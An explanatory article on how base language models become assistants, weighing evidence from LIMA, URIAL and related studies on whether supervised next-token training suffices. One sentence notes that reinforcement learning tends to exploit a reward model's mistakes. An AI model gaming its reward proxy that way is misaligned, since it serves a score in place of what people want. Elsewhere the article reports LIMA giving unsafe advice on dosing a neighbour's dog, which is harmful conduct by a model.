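# Is next-token training enough to make a useful AI assistant? What the research shows

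## What next-token loss is and how a model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict each piece of text from what comes before. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, developers train it further in a stage called post-training.

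Researchers disagree about what post-training has to contain. Some hold that it needs little more than further next-token prediction on a modest set of example conversations. Others hold that a good assistant must also learn from comparisons between answers, from rewards, or from its own attempts. Both views have experimental support. To interpret the experiments, readers need some understanding of the loss, the alternatives to it, and how researchers judge an assistant's usefulness.

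### The loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At every position in a text the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of a text. The next-token loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

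Next-token loss is also called cross-entropy, log loss or maximum likelihood. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Lowering the loss on a text therefore raises the probability of that exact text, which is where the name "maximum likelihood" comes from.

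For example, the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might have a response of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a special token that marks the end. A base model might give these tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.2 (the numbers are made up). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.51 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 1.71. After some training on such answers, the probabilities might rise to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which would reduce the three terms to 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 and the loss to 0.34. The loss would be zero if the model gave every token in the response a probability of 1.

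The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each actual token. The trained model still gives half of the probability at the first position to tokens other than "Paris". The loss on this example is the same whether that half goes to "The", which could start an equally good answer, or to "Lyon". Much of the dispute over whether the loss is enough is about this failure to distinguish good alternatives from bad ones.

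### Why a base model may not answer

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe. This is a reasonable prediction because requests on the web often appear in lists of similar requests, such as exercise sheets or indexes of questions. The loss favours whatever text usually comes next, which may or may not be an answer.

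This happens with real models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a page from January 2022, gives an example from the company's base model GPT-3. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote four more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

A base model may well have the knowledge needed for a good answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

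Hewitt and colleagues also measured the gap by comparing two small base models with copies they had fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of about a thousand demonstrations. An AI judge preferred the base model's response 2.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 4.7% for OLMo-7B, where 50% would mean equal quality.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to continue the same training on different text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response worth reproducing, and train the model to minimise next-token loss on them. They first format each demonstration with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. When someone later uses the model, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and after SFT the most likely continuation is an answer.

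The formula stays the same, but developers usually count the loss only on the response. In the example about France, the model still uses the question's tokens for each prediction, but they add nothing to the sum. For conversations with several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) counts every assistant turn and masks every user turn, while some developers count only the final assistant turn. Lambert says that SFT uses smaller batches than pretraining and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten to a hundred times lower.

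Masking the prompt is conventional but not obviously best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction in the loss too, leaving out only the template's markers. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and 35 ways of weighting prompt tokens against response tokens. On average scores across five benchmarks, the conventional weighting was not the best for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and full weight on both parts was best for one. The best weighting beat the conventional one by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That margin is somewhat inflated, because it compares the best of 35 settings with a single fixed one, on the same benchmarks used to pick the best. Still, an experiment that finds a weakness in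 SFT has tested only one of several versions of it.

### Training on judgements

A demonstration shows the model what to write, but not how much better that response is than another or which responses to avoid. The other post-training methods supply this information by adding a judgement of the responses.

A **reward model** is a language model that developers have converted to output a single score for a response. They fit it to pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or an AI has marked one as better. In the usual form, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

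$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of two points thus means an 88% probability. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded verdicts, which is mathematically similar to next-token loss, except that the model predicts verdicts instead of tokens.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** uses that score to train the model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without a restraint like this, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of training on demonstrations, then training a reward model on comparisons, then applying reinforcement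 learning.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model, and the model generates no responses during training. For each pair, the loss uses the change in each response's log-probability relative to the starting model. Training increases the change for the better response minus the change for the worse one.

**Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers** replaces the reward model with a program. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs tests. A correct response typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made this method well known, and according to Lambert, reinforcement learning now accounts for a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models.

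Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two kinds of objective side by side. SFT averages over responses that a dataset provides, while reinforcement learning averages over responses that the model itself generates. Researchers call responses of the latter kind on-policy data. (In work on preferences they often use the term loosely, for responses from a slightly earlier version of the same model.)

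It is tempting to conclude that next-token loss goes with other people's text and reinforcement learning with the model's own. But a developer can also sample many responses from a model, keep the good ones and train on them with the ordinary next-token loss, which is rejection sampling. DeepSeek did this with R1. After a long run of reinforcement learning, it sampled and filtered responses to build a set of about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned on them. The loss at that stage was the plain one, though the text came from a model that rewards had shaped. The loss and the source of the data are separate choices:

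| Method | Loss or objective | Who writes the responses | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human demonstrations | Next-token loss | People | In the choice of writers and examples |
| Distillation | Next-token loss, in its simplest form | Another model, usually stronger | In whatever training shaped that model |
| Rejection sampling | Next-token loss | The model itself | In the filter |
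| DPO | Gap between better and worse response | The model itself, other models or people | In the marked pairs |
| RLHF | Expected score, less drift | The model itself | In the reward model |
| RL with checked answers | Expected score | The model itself | In the checking program |

### How researchers measure usefulness

None of these losses measures whether the finished assistant is any good. For that, researchers rely on four kinds of test.

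The most direct way to judge an assistant is to ask people. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user sends the same instruction to two anonymous models and votes for the better response, and the site converts the votes into ratings. These ratings reflect what users like in practice, but collecting votes costs too much to do at every step of development. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that voters may pay more attention to surface features than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. Lambert observes that average users often favour longer answers.

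An AI judge is a cheap substitute for human raters. Many of the experiments on small demonstration sets use AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both respond to each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. It depends on the baseline, so win rates from experiments with different baselines are not comparable.

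The judge also strongly favors longer answers. Dubois and colleagues compared the baseline model with itself after adding one line to the prompt. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction helps, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone could still move one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. A gap of a few points on AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

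A program can check some instructions without a judge, such as to write more than 400 words or to use no commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval from 25 types of these instructions across 541 prompts. GPT-4 at the time followed 84% of the individual instructions and satisfied every instruction in 77% of the prompts. The score is objective and easy to reproduce, but very narrow. Nonsense without commas passes the comma test, and no such program can check whether a response has a funny tone. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside IFBench, a harder successor that checks 58 types of constraint in the same way.

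Finally, researchers measure accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics, programming, or the roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, which span 57 subjects. These tests measure whether a model can get things right, but they don't measure whether its explanations are clear or its manner is tolerable. The scores can also be misleading about ability. Lambert notes that changing the prompt's format can drop a score from 60% to near zero, and that test questions often leak into training data.

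Whether a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations is enough depends partly on which test a researcher runs. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on selected subsets of demonstrations with models fine-tuned on the full set. The models trained on subsets scored higher on knowledge and answer quality, but those trained on the full set scored higher on IFEval.

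### Three questions

The claim that next-token training is enough can mean at least three things, and the literature often merges them.

*Are a few demonstrations enough?* If a thousand examples turn a base model into a good assistant, the base model must already have most of what the assistant needs.

*Is the next-token loss enough, whatever the source of the data?* Here the question is only whether developers ever need a different loss. There may be millions of examples, and they may come from people, a stronger model, or the model's own filtered attempts.

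*Can developers make an assistant with no comparisons or rewards anywhere in its history?* This is hard to test because it depends on everything that shaped the training text. Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant from 2024, was trained on about a million demonstrations, largely from other models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 assistants among the models that went through DPO, so a model trained on their answers inherits the effect of comparisons even if its own developers never collect any. Pretraining doesn't avoid the problem either, since developers now commonly mix instruction data into it, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. They included OLMo-7B in their experiments because its makers had not deliberately done so.

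These questions can have different answers. Suppose training on a thousand demonstrations gives a model a pleasant manner but leaves it poor at mathematics, and training on a million solutions from a stronger model, still with the next-token loss, then makes it good at mathematics. This would show that the next-token loss was enough, but that a thousand demonstrations were not. If the stronger model learned its mathematics from rewards, the experiment would not show whether the same result was possible without using rewards at any stage.

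## The case that a thousand examples are nearly enough

The best-known evidence that a few demonstrations are enough is *LIMA*, short for "less is more for alignment" (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023). *LIMA* fine-tuned a base model from Meta on 1,000 demonstrations with the ordinary next-token loss, using no reward model or reinforcement learning. The dataset and the resulting model are also called LIMA. When people compared the model's answers with GPT-4's, they preferred LIMA's or saw no significant difference in 43% of cases.

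Most developers were then working with far more data. Researchers had built the first large instruction datasets by rewriting existing language-processing benchmarks as questions and answers. The model T0 was trained on one such collection, called P3. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) reports that another, FLAN v2, grew to more than 15 million examples across 1,836 tasks. Many of these tasks call for an answer of only a few words, so they don't closely resemble what people ask of an assistant. Alpaca's dataset, from early 2023, came closer, with 52,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model, 52 times as many examples as LIMA used.

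### The thousand demonstrations

The LIMA team wanted varied prompts and responses in a consistent style. They took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange sites, half of them technical and half on subjects such as cooking and English. Another 200 examples came from the how-to site wikiHow, with the title as the prompt and the article as the response, and 150 came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a given premise. The team wrote 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from an older instruction dataset.

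The team kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10. They then filtered out answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. In many of the responses they wrote themselves, they acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that this consistent format helped. For the thirteen prompts that asked for something harmful, they wrote full or partial refusals and explained the reasons.

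The set totals about 750,000 tokens. The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but average 1,811 tokens each, so they make up nearly half of the text. LIMA was therefore trained largely on long, well-organised answers, and both people and AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher.

LIMA's base model was the version of LLaMA with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), its pretraining covered 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly two million times as many as LIMA's dataset. About 2% of those tokens came from Stack Exchange, with the answers to each question sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The model had therefore trained on roughly 28 billion tokens of people answering questions before the LIMA team added its thousand examples. Human comparisons also shaped those examples, since users' votes decided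 which Stack Exchange answers were included, although the training loss never involved a rejected answer.

The team trained the model with ordinary SFT for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. With 32 examples per batch, that is only about 470 updates to the model. They added a special token to mark the end of each turn and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit memorisation.

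### The comparison with other assistants

Of the 300 test prompts, 70 were popular Reddit questions, and members of the team wrote the other 230. A different group wrote the training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact, and the team acknowledged that this gave them some shared assumptions.

In April 2023, the team collected one response to each prompt from each of five other models. Three of them had gone through reinforcement learning: Claude, GPT-4, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model also known as text-davinci-003. The fourth was Bard, Google's chatbot. The team made the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two responses and marked whether one was significantly better or neither was.

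| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | LIMA worse | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |

The well-known figures are in the last column, which counts every tie in LIMA's favour. Counted the same way, GPT-4 was equal or better in 82% of cases. Workers who had a preference chose GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that evaluators had preferred LIMA's answers to GPT-4's 43% of the time, but that figure includes ties. They preferred LIMA's answers in 18% of cases.

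As a critical forum post, *MetaAI*, points out, workers recorded a tie whenever they found neither answer "significantly" better, even if they slightly preferred one. The post estimates that if workers had been forced to choose, LIMA would have won 29% of the time against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003. This estimate assumes that workers' preferences follow a bell curve.

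These rates do not isolate the effect of post-training, because most of the opponents started from different base models. GPT-4's was probably much stronger than LLaMA, so losing to GPT-4 says little against LIMA's fine-tuning. The win over DaVinci003 has the opposite problem. DaVinci003 descends from GPT-3, and Touvron and colleagues found that even a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. LIMA's lead over a model trained with RLHF may therefore owe more to better pretraining than to better demonstrations. The lead was also small. If each prompt produced one verdict, it was about 132 wins to 105, and two equally good models would differ by that much about 8% of the time. (GPT-4, when the team used it as the judge, gave LIMA a clearer lead of 54% to 23%.)

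Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B holds the base model fixed, and there LIMA's thousand chosen examples beat Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written ones by two to one. It is less clear that careful selection was the reason. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. Two AI judges consistently preferred these models to ones trained on carefully selected sets, including LIMA's. This supports the claim that a thousand examples can achieve a lot, but it also suggests that much of what the judges liked was length.

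LIMA's five original opponents are now several generations old, which makes them a poor standard of comparison. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2023) listed AlpacaEval win rates against DaVinci003 of 62.7% for LIMA, 92.7% for Meta's own Llama 2 Chat 70B and 95.3% for GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat had a newer base model and 1.4 million annotated examples. LIMA's original test also covered only single replies of at most 2,048 tokens, so it cannot show how a model like LIMA would handle the long tasks with tools that people now give assistants.

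### How good the answers were

Comparison with polished products sets a high bar, so the LIMA team also graded 50 of the model's answers without comparing them to other systems' answers. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable. The other six failed to do what the prompt asked.

Of these 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the team added 13 more to the remaining seven. Of these 20 answers, 45% were excellent and 20% failed, which is not much worse than the results for the original 50. One prompt asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about a Californian electricity company, and LIMA produced a passable one. But 20 answers is a small sample, and the people who graded them had built the model.

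Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The team did not report how safely the other models answered the same prompts, so these figures do not show whether RLHF would have done better.

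### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained smaller LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, on different datasets. Each dataset had at least 2,000 examples because training these models on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6.

Training on Stack Exchange data filtered for quality and style gave an average grade of 3.83, compared with 3.33 without the filters. Training on wikiHow, where the responses are good but every prompt is a "how to" question, gave 3.49. The team concluded that good responses and varied prompts both help, but acknowledged that wikiHow differs from Stack Exchange in other ways too. When they increased the filtered Stack Exchange data in steps from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, the grade stayed flat.

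That flat line is the main evidence that more data adds little, but there are two reasons to doubt it. The first is that ChatGPT graded the answers, and its instructions reserved the top grade for those made easy to read "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". Models learn layout quickly, so a test that rewards it will tend to show quick learning and could easily miss an improvement in accuracy.

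The other reason is that a team with several of the same authors soon found the opposite. For their model Humpback, Li and colleagues had a language model write instructions to which passages of web text would be good answers, then had a fine-tuned model rate the resulting pairs. Training on unfiltered pairs did not help, however many they used. Training on the best-rated pairs helped more and more as the number grew. They summarised the effect of quantity with the formula

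$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate against DaVinci003, $N$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ the gain from multiplying the data by a fixed factor. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 6.95 for Humpback's data, 2.86 for LIMA's, 1.99 for Alpaca's and 0.22 for FLAN v2's. FLAN's millions of examples were thus poor value for this purpose, as the LIMA team would have predicted. But with 45,000 good examples, Humpback 65B reached a win rate of 83.7%, against 62.7% for LIMA from the same base model. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, for which AlpacaEval did not yet correct. Still, a thousand examples had not exhausted what demonstrations could do, even with the plain next-token loss.

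Jha and colleagues independently tested LIMA's data on two MosaicML base models. They compared it with two instruction sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, mostly short questions and answers. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the models trained on LIMA, but those models did worse than the ones trained on the larger sets on a suite of 34 benchmarks, including MMLU.

The next experiment weakens this apparent case for more data. Models trained on a random sample of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger sets matched those trained on the full sets on the benchmarks, but GPT-4 rated them poorly. Training on 1,000 examples from each source worked well on both kinds of test. So a small dataset was enough in each case, provided it resembled the test.

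### Thirty conversations

Each of LIMA's training examples had one prompt and one response. Even so, in ten live conversations the model often referred back sensibly to earlier turns. But in six of the ten it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges, and overall it failed on 15 of 42 turns.

The team then added 30 conversations to the dataset, 10 they wrote and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again. Failures fell to 1 turn in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

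This is the most persuasive result in the paper. Nobody could learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples alone, so the base model must have had most of the ability already. A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. LIMA did not use the headings requested for a coffee shop's marketing plan when it was trained without six examples of structured documents. It used the headings when those six were included, although none of them was a marketing plan.

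In the same experiments, the original thousand examples did not give LIMA either skill reliably, and the team had to notice each gap and write demonstrations to fill it. If every kind of request needs its own few dozen examples, a general assistant may need many more than a thousand. The team also warned that writing such examples takes considerable effort and is hard to scale up.

### Better answers, worse predictions

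An appendix to the paper reports a finding that makes it harder to rely on the loss alone. During training, the team tracked LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples held out of the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so a loss of 1.79 is a perplexity of 6 and a loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10. Developers usually stop training when perplexity on held-out text rises, because they take it as a sign that the model is memorising its training data.

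LIMA's perplexity rose during training, and so did ChatGPT's grades for its answers. The team saw similar trends with smaller models and other mixtures of data. Since they could not use perplexity to decide when to stop training, they used 50 development prompts to compare copies of the model saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, and picked one by hand.

A model can get worse at predicting good answers while getting better at writing them, because it has to write only one good answer. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a news text that contains the words "Manchester City". After "Manchester", the base model Llama 3.1 8B gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%. Carlsson's team then trained it on 2,000 short passages until the training loss was almost zero, and the probabilities became 93% and 2%. The loss on the actual word,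 "City", rose from 1.56 to 3.91. Yet both versions would write "Manchester United" if they always chose the likeliest word, and that is equally good English. An overconfident model gets a high loss wherever the human author chose a different word, however good the model's own text is.

In their experiment, perplexity on the opening words of the test passages rose from 36 to 389. The share of the model's longer continuations that people judged at least as good as the original text also rose, from 26% to 43%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the base model tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most likely word. The base model reached 38.5% when it sampled words more freely.

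Overtraining also does more than make a model confident. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) artificially sharpened a small base model's probabilities until they were as concentrated as those of an overtrained copy. The base model's text stayed just as repetitive, and its most likely token differed from the overtrained copy's at 43% of positions. These two studies concern stories and articles rather than an assistant's answers, but they make LIMA's result much easier to understand.

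Falling loss doesn't guarantee quality either. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict a person's comment and the position it takes. The loss on held-out comments fell from 4.35 to 2.51, but accuracy in predicting the position ended at 19.5%, below the base model's 27.8%.

Held-out loss is still useful. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating the demonstrations for more epochs kept raising a model's scores after SFT, even as its held-out loss rose. But models with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning. A developer who stops at SFT, as the LIMA team did, can reasonably ignore the rising loss, but one who plans to add reinforcement learning probably shouldn't.

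This finding limits the claim that next-token loss is enough. Lowering the loss on the demonstrations produced the assistant, but choosing the version with the lowest loss on unseen text would have meant choosing the wrong one, so people had to read the model's answers to decide. Fifty prompts provide very little feedback, but it is feedback on the model's own answers, which LIMA's training left out.

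### From the results to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues presented LIMA as strong evidence for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, by which they meant post-training in general, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that if post-training mostly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, and the small set they tried worked well.

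The argument begins with a direct experimental result. A base model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples gave good answers to new prompts, at least for single requests for advice, explanation or prose, and by the standards of 2023.

We can also safely infer that the knowledge in those answers came from pretraining, because a dataset of 750,000 tokens is too small to contain everything LIMA's answers evidently drew on, from George Carlin's style to how to market a coffee shop.

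The inference that fine-tuning on a thousand examples taught only a format is much weaker, because the number of examples does not measure how much the training changed the model. Fifteen passes through the data might make a model more reliable at something it could previously do only occasionally, and whether that counts as a new capability or a new format is partly a matter of definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the original statement of the hypothesis never precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and that critics have exploited this imprecision.

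The LIMA team also did not run a test that could separate ability from style. *MetaAI* criticises them for reporting no benchmarks. One commenter replied that human judgement is generally better than benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. That is a fair defence for judging whether people like the assistant, but it does not help much in judging whether fine-tuning changed what the model can do, since a crowd worker may well prefer a fluent answer with a mistake in it. The lower benchmark scores that Jha and colleagues found do not answer that question either, because the larger datasets might have taught their models new abilities or just the habit of answering briefly.

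The final step of the argument generalizes from LIMA to all post-training, and the experiment gives little support for that. LIMA claimed that its results showed the importance of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Showing this would have required training the same LLaMA model with RLHF and comparing it with LIMA's model. Even if a thousand demonstrations mostly teach a model format, RLHF with a hundred thousand comparisons might teach it something else.

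Under the hypothesis, pretraining has already produced nearly everything an assistant needs, so much less than LIMA's dataset should also be enough to bring it out. This prediction is easier to test. Hewitt and colleagues, for instance, later trained on LIMA's responses without the prompts, and others have tried changing no parameters at all.

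## The case that the base model already contains the assistant

If pretraining produces nearly everything an assistant needs, a tuned model should mostly predict the same tokens as its base model, and something much weaker than LIMA's fine-tuning should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Researchers began testing both ideas within months of LIMA. They compared tuned and base models token by token, replaced fine-tuning with a prompt, trained on answers without questions, and adjusted a base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules.

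### Comparing predictions token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

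"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which had gone through SFT and RLHF. On average over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens the chat model produced ranked first under the base model, and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Two other pairs, whose tuned models had gone through SFT alone, had similarly few tokens outside the top three.

The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its weight and length fell mostly at unshifted positions. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could complete a fluent answer. The two models differed most near the beginning of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

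Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Why the overlap may understate the change

The comparison tests the base model on text that the tuned model wrote. By the time the base model has to predict "Chihuahua", the tuned model has already begun answering the question and set the answer's form and first sentence. Without that text, the base model might have written another question. If the models agreed 77.7% of the time at every position, independently, they would agree on all of the first ten tokens only about 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the disagreements cluster at the start.

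Much of any fluent text is easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the base model's first choice matched the tokens of a bad answer. A token in the top three can also be very unlikely, because a model that gives its first choice a 95% probability may give its third less than 1%.

A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The two models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions. The team had the base model solve problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed greatly, up to a fixed number of times.

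Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the text, with tokens from the trained model raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Swapping about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to about 8%, though most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

This experiment tested mathematics rather than conversation. The base model could complete many more solutions after a few of the trained model's tokens had steered it toward a better approach, so it already had much of the ability. But it did not reliably find those approaches alone, and the trained model determined both where to intervene and which tokens to use. Hewitt's team makes a similar point about chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change,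 and how, could be very complicated.

The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's ranking method to models trained for reasoning and found that reinforcement learning changed the base model's token choices much less than SFT did, though both were effective. *Sparse but Critical* also found that SFT changed a larger share of tokens. If changing few tokens made training superficial, reinforcement learning would be more superficial than SFT.

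### URIAL: three examples instead of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues also tried to make an assistant without changing any of the model's parameters. They used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Their prompt, called URIAL, starts with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example questions with answers and then the user's question. The example questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money.

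The team rewrote the answers in the style of systems like ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suited the question, and a short summary. In the answer about torture, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive. The description and examples take up 1,011 tokens and are the same for every user.

To test the method, the team used 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful or adversarial ones. GPT-4 graded the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the others for safety. These are the averages over all six grades:

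| Base model | Question in a plain template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models did better with a prompt of about 700 words than with the developer's own tuning. Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 even with a single example.

The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. When the team used plain examples in the prompt, without the rewriting or the description, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. Its answers were also shorter, at 87 words compared with 200 for URIAL. AI judges give higher scores to long, engaging answers, so it is hard to know how much of URIAL's advantage came from better content.

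The top scores on the test were also close to the maximum. GPT-4 scored 4.80, barely ahead of Llama-2-70B with URIAL, although the open models were clearly weaker at coding and mathematics. The team thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

### How far a prompt can go

Several of the researchers behind *Long Is More for Alignment* soon repeated the comparison on more models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. A selection of their results follows, with each developer's tuned model for comparison:

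| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL was ahead only in the first turn, and only for the two models on which Lin's team had already reported a win. It trailed by much more on newer models. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, URIAL's first-turn score hardly changed, while the tuned model's rose by 1.6 points. Meta's newer post-training evidently added something that URIAL's three examples could not bring out. We can't identify it from this comparison, because the tuned models had gone through far more than SFT on a few demonstrations.

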